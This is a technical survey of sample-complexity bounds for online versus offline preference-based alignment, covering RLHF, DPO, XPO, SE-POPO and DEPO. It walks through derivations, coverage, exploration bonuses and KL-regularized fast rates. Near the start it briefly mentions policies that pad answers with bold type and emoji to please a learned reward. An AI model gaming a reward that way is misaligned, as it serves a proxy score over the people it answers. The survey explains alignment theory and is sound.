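# Sample complexity of online preference-based alignment: what near-linear bounds require and how they compare with offline RLHF

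## How preference learning works and what its sample complexity counts

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to score either one, so the training data usually consists of comparisons. Collecting them takes money and time, and much of the theory is about how many a learner needs. The sample complexity is the number of labelled comparisons needed to bring the error below a target ε with high probability.

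Until recently, the known bounds for RLHF grew as 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the first RLHF bound that grows as 1/ε when ε is small. Later work reached the same order under other assumptions, for learners that collect comparisons during training and for those that use a fixed dataset. These results rely on terms that leave several choices about what to count unstated.

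### From comparisons to a policy

Theorists treat the language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(a|x) to each possible response a to a prompt x. Most also treat the whole response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Each round has one prompt, one action and one piece of feedback, and the action doesn't affect later prompts. For each training example, someone draws a prompt, a model generates two responses, and an annotator (a person or another language model) marks the better one.

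To learn from such marks one has to assume something about how they relate to quality. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a hidden reward r(x,a) for each response and sets

P(a¹ preferred to a² | x) = σ(r(x,a¹) − r(x,a²)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A reward advantage of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of 5 gives 99.3%. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. This is harmless, because the shift does not change the best policy either. The flat ends of the sigmoid are a bigger problem, because telling an advantage of 5 from an advantage of 6 means telling a 99.3% chance of winning from a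 99.8% chance, which takes a great many labels. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) regard a factor exponential in the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and they find it in all the earlier guarantees for that model, offline and online.

The learner then fits a reward function by maximum likelihood. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the other, it minimizes

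−Σ log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻))

over some class of candidate functions. In practice the candidate is a neural network, often the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. The theorems nearly always assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class.

Maximizing the fitted reward outright goes badly, because the fit is only trustworthy near the responses in the data. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that fill their answers with bold type and emoji to please a learned reward. The standard remedy is to penalize distance from the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before preference training:

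J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty has weight 1/η, so a smaller η means a heavier penalty. Many papers write β or γ for this weight. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses η itself for the penalty weight, the reverse of the convention above.

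This objective has an exact solution:

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(η r(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and so it stays random. A response that π₀ can produce, π* can produce too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that with rewards between 0 and 1 the ratio π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x) always lies between e^(−η) and e^η. At η = 1 the upper limit is 2.7. At η = 10 it is about 22,000, which permits almost anything.

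Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,a) = (1/η) log(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + (1/η) log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But Z depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Putting a trainable policy π in place of π* and applying maximum likelihood gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

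−Σ log σ( (1/η) log(π(a⁺|x)/π₀(a⁺|x)) − (1/η) log(π(a⁻|x)/π₀(a⁻|x)) ).

Minimizing this loss trains the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage. The target is still π*. Training is simpler and takes less computation, but the derivation alone gives no reason to expect it to need fewer labels.

### Offline and online protocols

Offline learning goes through its steps once:

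1. For each of n prompts, sample two responses, typically both from π₀.
2. Collect one label for each pair.
3. Train on the n labelled pairs, by fitting a reward and optimizing against it or by minimizing the DPO loss, and return the result.

The responses in a public dataset often come from someone else's model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that π₀ at least resembles the model that produced the data.

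Online learning repeats a loop for T rounds. In the version that Xie and colleagues describe as the standard protocol, round t runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy π_t.
2. Obtain a label for the pair.
3. Add the labelled pair to those from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain on the enlarged dataset to get π_(t+1).

Online algorithms differ in where the two responses come from, how many labels they collect per round, and which labels each update uses. In the algorithms that Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues analyze, one response comes from the current policy and the other from π₀. Xiong and colleagues collect m labels per round instead of one. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, also work in batches, but each update uses only the newest batch. Industrial practice is closer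 to the batched versions. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 retrained roughly weekly. They also report that the Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mix throughout, which strictly makes its method a hybrid of the online and offline protocols.

Measured by preference labels, the classic pipeline is offline, even though the model generates new responses throughout the reinforcement learning stage. Those responses are on-policy because they come from the model being trained, but a reward model fitted beforehand scores them, and no annotator sees them. A method therefore needs more than newly generated text to count as online.

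In the theoretical literature, the online protocol is older than the offline one. It goes back to dueling bandits, a problem from around 2010 in which a learner picks two options per round and observes only which one wins. Work on learning from preferences over whole sequences of actions, in robotics and elsewhere, followed within a few years, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined this kind of learning with deep reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues note that the bandit literature assumed labels arrive online, whereas language models typically learn from a fixed batch.

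### Labels, responses and rounds

The sample complexity of a training run could mean at least three things: the number of labels it uses, the number of responses it generates or the number of times it retrains the model. An online learner that goes through 20 rounds with 500 labels in each uses 10,000 labels, generates at least 20,000 responses and retrains 20 times. With one label per round, it would use the same 10,000 labels but retrain 10,000 times, which is impractical with a large model. An offline learner with 10,000 labels trains once. A method can keep any one of these numbers low while letting the others grow. For instance, it can reduce the number of labels by generating dozens of responses per prompt and sending only the most informative pair to an annotator.

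Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, keep the counts apart explicitly. They reserve "sample complexity" for interactions with the environment and use "query complexity" for calls to human evaluators, and it is the second that corresponds to sample complexity as defined above. Their main result is a reduction from learning with preferences to learning with numerical rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs as usual, and an interface supplies the rewards it needs:

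1. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the comparisons so far, and one fixed response τ₀ as a yardstick.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new response τ, the interface checks whether all functions in the set roughly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀).
3. If they agree, it returns that value and no annotator is involved.
4. If they disagree, annotators compare τ with τ₀ many times. The interface averages the answers, inverts the sigmoid to get a reward, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

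Disagreement cannot go on for long if the class of reward functions is simple, as measured by its eluder dimension d. This is roughly the number of times a new input can still be surprising given the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of interactions is exactly the same as for the reward-based algorithm, and that the number of comparisons is of order d²/(α²g²), up to logarithms. Here g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward range. A wider reward range extends into the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve, which makes α smaller and increases the number of comparisons. For reward differences up to 1, 1/α² is about 26, and for differences up to 5 it is about 22,600.

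Learning from preferences is therefore not fundamentally harder than learning from rewards, at least when the link between the two is known. This matters because several of the sharpest bounds in the field are for numerical rewards. For example, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyze reward feedback and remark that their results extend readily to preferences. But Wang and colleagues' reduction does not give that extension at the fast rate. For the standard algorithms they consider, the tolerance g shrinks in proportion to ε, which puts the label count back at 1/ε². A near-linear label count needs a separate proof, which Wu and colleagues later gave for the Bradley–Terry model.

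### From regret to a number of comparisons

ε usually bounds the suboptimality gap, J(π*) − J(π), which is the value of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.01 is one per cent of the reward scale. J may or may not include the KL penalty, and this choice can determine the rate. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with very small error on the regularized objective may still do poorly on plain reward. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) follows the best earlier results in using plain reward for the offline goal and regularized reward for the online one, so its offline and online bounds are not directly comparable.

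Online theory mostly proves bounds on regret, the sum of the suboptimality gaps of π₁, …, π_T. Turning regret into a sample complexity takes one step. Form the policy π̄ whose probabilities are the average of those of the T policies. Its expected reward is exactly the average of their expected rewards. The KL divergence is convex, so its penalty is at most the average of their penalties. The gap of π̄ is therefore at most Regret(T)/T. With one label per round, two cases cover most of the literature:

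- If regret is at most c√T, the gap is at most c/√T, and getting it below ε takes T = c²/ε² labels.
- If regret is at most c·log T, the gap is at most c·log T/T, and getting it below ε takes about (c/ε)·log(c/ε) labels.

The second conversion appears as a lemma in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues. Deploying an average of ten thousand language models is impractical, but a single policy can be returned instead. Xie and colleagues return the best policy of the run, which is at least as good as the average, but finding it requires validation data. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) returns a policy drawn at random from the run, which gives a high-probability guarantee with about 1/ε² episodes. The averaging argument gives no guarantee for the last policy, although that is the obvious one to return.

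A regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity bound, but not the reverse, because a learner can incur large regret by spending its rounds on poor but informative responses and still find an excellent policy quickly. Regret does not apply to an offline learner, which deploys nothing while it collects data, so online and offline methods have to be compared by sample complexity.

The size of the difference depends on ε. The table sets every constant to 1. Its last column gives the number of rounds T at which log T/T falls to ε, so it includes the logarithm that bounds stated "up to logarithmic factors" omit.

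| Target ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | about 650 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 9,100 |

At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, a 1/ε² rate requires 10,000 comparisons and a 1/ε rate requires 100, or about 650 with the logarithmic factor included. Halving ε quadruples the first count and roughly doubles the second. Constants can erase this advantage. The fast bounds rely on the KL penalty to make the objective curve around its optimum. A weak penalty, which corresponds to a large η, gives little curvature, so these bounds carry a factor of at least η. With η = 100 and ε = 0.01, η/ε is also 10,000.

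### What "near-linear" can refer to

Papers use "linear" for several different quantities. Ji and colleagues emphasize that their regret bound is linear in K, the number of possible responses, whereas the best earlier analysis gave K². This is an improvement when there are few possible responses. For text, linearity in K would be useless by itself, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens each. Results for language models therefore depend on the complexity of the reward class instead of the number of responses. The bound from Ji and colleagues also has a fast rate in T, but that is separate from its linearity in K, since a sample complexity of K/ε² would also be linear in K.

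In the paper by Kim and colleagues, the total number of labels is proportional to a coverage coefficient times log(1/ε), where ε is the error measured as distance from π* itself. The number of labels therefore grows linearly with coverage but much more slowly than linearly in 1/ε. They also use "linear convergence" in the number of rounds, an optimization term meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, so log(1/ε) rounds are enough. From here on, "near-linear" means that the number of labels grows as 1/ε up to logarithmic factors, unless the sentence names another quantity.

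### Coverage: when the better response is rare

The remaining factor is coverage, which is how well the policy that generated the data samples the responses that the target policy is likely to produce. For example, suppose a single prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and π₀ produces B once in a thousand times.

Suppose an offline learner collects 1,000 labels on pairs from π₀. A pair is useful only if it contains one A and one B, since comparing A with A reveals nothing. On average, two of the pairs will be useful, and there is a 14% chance that none will be. Each useful label also has a 27% chance of favouring the wrong response. The learner would need about 50,000 labels to get 100 useful comparisons, whereas 200 would be enough if π₀ produced the two responses equally often. The dependence on ε is the same in both cases, but the number of labels differs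 by a factor of 250.

Whether this matters depends on the penalty. At η = 2, the formula for π* raises the probability of B from 0.1% to only 0.7%. The gap between π₀ and the optimum is then about 0.002, so π₀ already meets a target of ε = 0.01 without any labels. At η = 10, the optimal policy produces B 96% of the time, and the gap is 0.31. In plain reward, π₀ falls short of the best possible policy by 0.999 in both cases. A low sample complexity under strong regularization can therefore reflect little more than how close π₀ already was to the regularized optimum.

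A coverage coefficient measures the mismatch, and larger values are worse. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the average, over responses from the target policy, of the target's probability divided by the data policy's probability. In the example, this average is 1.04 at η = 2 and about 915 at η = 10. Real responses share features, so a label on one carries information about similar ones. The formal conditions in offline theory account for this, which gives smaller coefficients than raw probability ratios would.

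An online learner begins from the same π₀ and at first has the same trouble. Feedback starts to help only once the learner samples a useful pair. If the label favours B, the next policy produces B more often, and later pairs are more informative. Xie and colleagues prove that, with two responses and a weak penalty (η above about 11.5), there are reference policies for which online DPO learns very slowly. With constant probability, every policy in the run stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to ½·e^(η/8) rounds. At η = 100 that is about 134,000 rounds, each with a fresh label.

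## Online learning with an exploration bonus

Online DPO learns only about responses that its current policy produces. An exploration bonus is a term added to the training loss that moves the policy towards responses with little data. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). Xie and colleagues designed it to avoid the exponential delay that, by their lower bound, online DPO can suffer.

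### How online DPO gets stuck

The proof uses one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward 1/2. π₀ produces the good one with probability e^(−η/8), which is about four in a million at η = 100. The learner can choose between only two policies, π₀ and the optimum π*. It starts from π₀, so in nearly every round both sampled responses are the mediocre one. Because the two responses are identical, the label is random with equal odds, and the log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy. π₀ and π* then fit the data equally well, and the learner may keep π₀. With probability at least 1/4, the learner sees only such pairs for ½·e^(η/8) rounds and may keep π₀ throughout.

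The result depends on how the learner breaks ties, because a learner that broke them in favour of π* would reach the optimum after one round. Unfavourable tie-breaking is still realistic for language models, because a pair of identical responses contributes no gradient, so training that starts from π₀ stays at π₀.

A second construction works for any π₀, even a uniform one. It has K responses, with K between 4 and e^(η/8). The response that π₀ produces least often has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. Online DPO can then stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for K/2 rounds.

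Xie and colleagues state the two-response result for online DPO and add that the same proof works for offline DPO and for iterative DPO, which labels a large batch from each policy before retraining. Kim and colleagues cite the result, along with a theorem by Foster and colleagues, as proof of a broader claim, that any learner starting from π₀, online or offline, needs exponentially many samples. The result cannot hold for every such learner, because Xie and colleagues also prove that XPO, which starts from π₀, avoids the exponential factor in η.

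The lower bound also does not rule out fast rates in ε for learners without a bonus, since e^η is a constant once η is fixed. For greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues prove a logarithmic regret bound that has a factor of e^η, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) still has a factor of e^(2η). On-policy DPO converges quickly only with batches larger than a coverage threshold, which can be exponentially large.

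### The extra term in XPO

In each round of XPO, the learner samples one response a from the current policy and another, ã, from π₀, and an annotator labels the pair. The next policy is the one that minimizes

α Σ log π(ã|x) − Σ log σ( (1/η) log(π(a⁺|x)/π₀(a⁺|x)) − (1/η) log(π(a⁻|x)/π₀(a⁻|x)) ).

Both sums run over all rounds so far. The first is the bonus, whose strength α is proportional to 1/√T in the theory, and the second is the ordinary DPO loss. Minimizing the bonus shifts probability from responses that came from π₀ to other responses.

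In the two-response example, the DPO loss is still tied after the first pair of mediocre responses. But π* gives the mediocre response a lower probability than π₀ does, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of π*. XPO finds the optimum after one label, where online DPO may need 134,000 labels. It is this fast only because there are two policies to choose from. With a realistic class of policies, the bonus also favours many useless responses, and the learner has to try them to find out that they are worse.

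The bonus is a form of optimism, although nothing in it looks like an inflated reward. Suppose π is the best policy for some reward function r. The formula for the optimal policy then gives (1/η) log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) = r(x,a) − V(x), where V(x) = (1/η) log Z(x) is the highest regularized value that any policy can reach on prompt x under r. Averaging over responses from π₀ and reversing the sign gives

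V(x) − E_{a∼π₀}[r(x,a)] = −(1/η) · E_{a∼π₀}[log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x))].

The left side is the improvement over π₀ that r predicts. Lowering log π on responses from π₀ therefore amounts to choosing a reward function that predicts a large improvement from among those that fit the labels about equally well. The policy is good if that prediction is right. Otherwise, later comparisons contradict the prediction, and the DPO loss rules out that reward function.

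Two other groups released similar bonuses in the same week, called value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM). According to Xie and colleagues, SELM came without a sample complexity guarantee, while VPO's bound applies only to linear rewards and grows exponentially with η.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that bonuses of this family have no effect under a KL penalty. They prove that adding V alone as the bonus leaves the set of learned policies unchanged. This is plausible because adding a constant to every reward raises V without changing the fit or any policy. XPO's bonus also subtracts the reward of π₀, so the constant cancels. The two-response example confirms that XPO's bonus can change which policy the learner picks. Their proof therefore covers a simplified form of the bonus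 and does not apply to XPO's loss.

The source of the second response matters as much as the bonus. Xie and colleagues remark that sampling both responses from the current policy can fail even when π₀ has good coverage. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example using VPO, which samples both responses this way. The example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and π₀ produces each with probability 1/3. VPO's bonus measures uncertainty relative to a fixed comparison policy, which here mostly produces the first response. Until the learner samples that response, the other two look uncertain relative to it, so the bonus favours them. The learner then compares them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the first. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays 1/2 or more below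 the optimum for up to ½·e^(ηR_max) rounds, where R_max is the largest reward the learner allows for.

### Coverability and the 1/ε² bound

XPO's guarantee replaces the coverage of π₀ with a quantity called coverability. For a class Π of policies it is

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max over π in Π and all responses a of π(a|x)/μ(a|x),

where μ ranges over all distributions of responses. It measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class at once. The learner does not need to know that distribution. In the earlier example with responses A and B, at η = 10, π* produces B 957 times as often as π₀ does. The coverability of the class {π₀, π*} is only 1.96, because a μ that splits its probability about evenly between A and B covers both policies.

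The theorem assumes that π* lies in Π and that the reward implied by any policy in Π, (1/η)|log(π/π₀)|, is at most V_max, which should be around R_max for typical classes. After T rounds with one label each, the best policy of the run has, with high probability, a gap in regularized value of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Solving for T gives a sample complexity of about (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov(Π) · log|Π| / ε², up to logarithms. The number of policies enters only through its logarithm.

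The proof splits the gap of a policy π into two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) · E_{a∼π₀}[log π(a|x) − log π*(a|x)] + E_{a∼π, ã∼π₀}[error in the implied reward difference between a and ã].

The bonus controls the first part, since it favors policies that assign low log-probability to responses from π₀. The second part is a prediction error on the kind of pair that XPO labels next. The DPO loss keeps this error small on pairs like those already collected, so it can be large on new pairs only if π often produces responses that earlier policies rarely produced. Coverability limits how often this can happen.

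Coverability is at most e^(ηV_max), the bound given by choosing μ = π₀. This bound is small under a strong penalty, and π₀ then explores well enough by itself, so the bonus is mainly useful when the penalty is weak. Coverability also cannot exceed the number of policies in Π or the number of possible responses. The number of possible text responses is enormous, so the theorem is informative only if the policies in Π are similar enough to share a covering distribution. Nobody has measured coverability for a class of language models.

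The bound has no explicit factor that grows with η. The learner can therefore weaken the penalty as T increases and obtain a guarantee for plain reward, which a bound with a factor of e^η would not allow. The rate stays at 1/ε² even under a strong penalty, though Xie and colleagues expect that tighter bounds are possible in that case. The bonus also makes the loss non-convex even for simple policy classes, so the theorem assumes a minimization that training may not achieve.

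### Why the reward range enters exponentially

The factor e^(4R_max) comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Converting an error in the predicted win probability into an error in the reward difference requires dividing, roughly, by the slope σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

With n labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 1/√(n·σ′). The last column of the table gives the n needed to reduce this error to 0.1.

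| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

When the reward difference is large, each further unit multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.7. XPO's bound grows much faster. At R_max = 5, its e^(4R_max) factor is about 485 million, while the slope alone accounts for a factor of 150, so much of the exponent may come from the analysis.

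With XPO's way of sampling, however, the number of rounds needed can in fact grow exponentially with R_max. Li and Yan construct a case with three responses whose rewards are 0, R_max and R_max − 2, where π₀ almost always produces the worst. One of the responses in each pair comes from π₀, so nearly every comparison is between one of the two good responses and the bad one. The good response wins, and the learner can't tell which of the two good responses is better. If π₀ produces the good responses rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the gap stays above 0.01 for up to ½·e^(R_max) rounds, or about 11,000 rounds at R_max = 10.

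In this example, the reward difference between the two responses being compared is what matters, and the full reward range matters only because a poor comparison policy makes that difference large. Comparing the two good responses directly would give the better one an 88% chance of winning, and at that probability the sigmoid still has a slope of about 0.1.

### Replacing the comparison policy

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build SE-POPO on this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. SE-POPO runs a simpler algorithm, POPO, several times. In each run, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a comparison policy, π_sam, which stays fixed during the run. The first run uses π₀ as π_sam, and each later run uses the policy returned by the previous run.

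POPO also changes the bonus. XPO favours policies whose implied reward predicts a large gain over π₀, limited only by the reward range. POPO instead adds to the objective α times the predicted probability that a response from π beats one from π_sam. This probability cannot exceed 1, so once a response is predicted to win 99% of the time, predicting a higher reward for it barely increases the bonus.

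The matching measure of error is preference regret, which is the best policy's probability of beating π_sam minus π_t's, summed over T rounds. For POPO, this regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty, where d is the dimension of a linear preference model. R_max does not appear because the regret has not yet been converted from preferences into reward.

The conversion uses what Chen and colleagues call the preference-to-reward reduction. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y any response and y′ the response it is compared with. If r(y) − r(y′) ≤ 1, then

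r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

The proof has two cases. A response whose reward is at most 1 higher than that of y′ beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, or y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the win probabilities of y* and y against y′ differ by at least 1/20. The inequality then holds because no reward gap exceeds R_max. Otherwise, all three rewards are close together, and the inequality holds because the sigmoid is steep at small reward differences.

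The condition r(y) − r(y′) ≤ 1 requires a comparison policy nearly as good as the learned one. π₀ may fall short by almost R_max, so SE-POPO needs several runs. When π_sam is poor, the best policy beats it in almost every comparison. A policy with low preference regret must win nearly as often, so its reward must exceed that of π_sam by at least a constant. Each run improves the comparison policy by about one unit of reward, and after about R_max runs it is good enough for the lemma to apply.

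The total number of labels is of order d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε², up to logarithmic factors, where R is the class of candidate reward functions. The error ε is measured in reward without the penalty, and the penalty weight 1/η has to shrink faster than 1/√T. The main theorem assumes that winning probabilities are linear in known features, which fails when they are the sigmoid of a linear reward. An appendix replaces d with a more general complexity coefficient but does not show how that coefficient behaves as R_max grows.

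SE-POPO's bound shows that an exponential factor is not intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, at least under these assumptions, although Xie and colleagues had considered it so. SE-POPO's R_max⁷ is smaller than XPO's e^(4R_max) at every reward range, but both are upper bounds. Li and Yan's lower bound for sampling against π₀, ½·e^(R_max), overtakes R_max⁷ only when R_max is above about 22, even with all other factors set to 1. The theorems therefore do not establish that replacing the comparison policy saves labels at moderate reward ranges.

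Li and Yan replace the comparison policy in every round, pairing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. For a single prompt with A possible responses and no KL penalty, their regret bound converts to a sample complexity of about (A³R_max³ + A⁴R_max²)/ε². This grows more slowly with the reward range than SE-POPO's bound, but the factors of A make the result unusable for text as it stands. With a KL penalty, their regret grows as T^((1+1/η)/(2+1/η)), which corresponds to 1/ε^(2+1/η) labels, so the rate gets worse as the penalty gets stronger.

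### Experiments with SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues compare SE-POPO with iterative DPO and XPO, all starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A reward model supplies the preference labels, and each method runs for three iterations of sampling, labelling and training. The table gives the results after the third iteration. The same reward model is the judge for the first two rows of results, while AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a separate judge and corrects for response length.

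| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out training prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

On the held-out prompts, SE-POPO's win rate is one percentage point higher than DPO's, about a sixth of the 5.8 points that DPO gained in its third iteration. SE-POPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is larger, but Chen and colleagues chose the bonus strengths for both XPO and SE-POPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, which may have inflated the lead. Of nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO came first on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

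The experiments also use a different algorithm from the one analyzed. Both responses come from the current policy, the reference policy is reset after every iteration, and the third iteration uses no bonus. Even when the bonus is used, part of it is left out, because computing it would require generating new responses during each update. The comparison with XPO therefore tests a change in the form of the bonus, but not the scheduled replacement of π_sam that the R_max⁷ bound relies on.

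In a separate experiment that comes closer to answering that question, Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from π₀. After two iterations, the win rates over the initial model were 87.0% with both responses from the current policy and 86.8% with one from π₀. After three, they were 91.2% and 89.4%. The widening gap fits the theory, in which comparisons against a weak policy stop being informative once the learner usually wins them. The average rewards for the third iteration are harder to use because the printed table lists the higher one under the setting with π₀, which contradicts the paper's text. The two entries appear to be swapped.

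### Bonuses based on past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO and POPO contain no explicit record of which comparisons the learner has already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add one. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair of responses by a feature vector ψ, the difference between two vectors computed from the hidden states of a frozen language model. It accumulates the matrix V_t = λI + Σ ψψᵀ over past pairs, where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. It then assigns each new pair the uncertainty

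b_t = c_t · √(ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ),

where c_t sets the scale. This is large when ψ points in a direction that earlier comparisons have rarely covered, and it shrinks as they accumulate. DEPO adds b_t to the predicted reward difference inside the sigmoid of POPO's bonus, so an uncertain pair counts as a more likely win.

Zhang and colleagues bound the preference regret by order √T·log|R| + e^(O(S))·d·√T, where S limits the scale of the reward. The bound again grows as √T, so an average shortfall of ε in winning probability takes about 1/ε² labels. The exponential factor is absent from POPO's preference regret bound but reappears here because the uncertainty estimate has to hold where the sigmoid is flattest.

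They also give a second bound, meant as an improvement for tasks with diverse comparisons, but apart from logarithmic factors it is never better than the first. Comparisons are diverse if every direction in feature space has an average squared component of at least γ. The second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) plus a term that does not grow with T. Their features have length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

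The case for DEPO is therefore empirical. The experiments use nearly the same set-up as Chen and colleagues', with the same sampling for all methods. After three iterations, DEPO's win rate on held-out training prompts is 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for POPO, 72.9% for XPO and 72.5% for DPO. The reported uncertainties are 0.5 to 0.7 points. DEPO's labelled pairs also cover the feature space more evenly, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, compared with 73% for DPO.

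The differences are larger in programming, where a program is preferred if it passes more test cases. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained with DEPO solves 62.5% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench on the first attempt and 18.8% of the medium ones. DPO reaches 57.6% and 14.5%, and XPO and POPO are within a percentage point of DPO on both. On hard problems, all four methods score between 8.7% and 9.7%, so DEPO's advantage nearly disappears where good responses are rarest, which is the situation exploration bonuses are meant for.

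## How a fixed KL penalty lowers the sample count from 1/ε² to 1/ε

The bounds for XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO all grow as 1/ε² because their proofs don't use the curvature that the penalty gives the objective. Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this curvature to reduce the number of labels RLHF needs to about 1/ε. Their algorithm has no exploration bonus and collects labels in only two batches. Ji and colleagues attribute the first 1/ε rate for a regularized objective to a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues on multi-step problems. That bound is useless for text because it grows with the square of the number of states.

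### The gap as a KL divergence

The derivation starts from the formula for the reward behind DPO:

r(x,a) = (1/η) log(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + (1/η) log Z(x).

Substitute this into the objective J(π) for any policy π. The terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = E[(1/η) log Z(x)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) · KL(π‖π*).

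The identity is exact. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) states that it holds for every policy whose responses π₀ can also produce, so it doesn't matter how the learner arrived at the policy. The identity also predates RLHF theory. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, credits a multi-step version to papers from 2017 and 2020.

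Now suppose that a learner fits a reward r̂ and returns the policy that is optimal for it, π_est ∝ π₀·exp(ηr̂). Write Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r(x,a) for the error in the reward. Then π_est is π* with every probability multiplied by exp(ηΔ) and rescaled, so for each prompt

KL(π_est‖π*) = η · E_{a∼π_est}[Δ] − log E_{a∼π*}[exp(ηΔ)].

To first order in Δ, both terms equal η times the average error under π*, so they cancel. The remainder is quadratic:

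J(π*) − J(π_est) ≈ (η/2) · Var_{a∼π*}(Δ),

averaged over prompts. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no variance and costs nothing, which is fortunate because comparisons cannot reveal it.

The cancellation occurs because π* maximizes a smooth objective, so a small change in the policy barely lowers it. The KL penalty ensures that a small error in the reward changes the policy only slightly.

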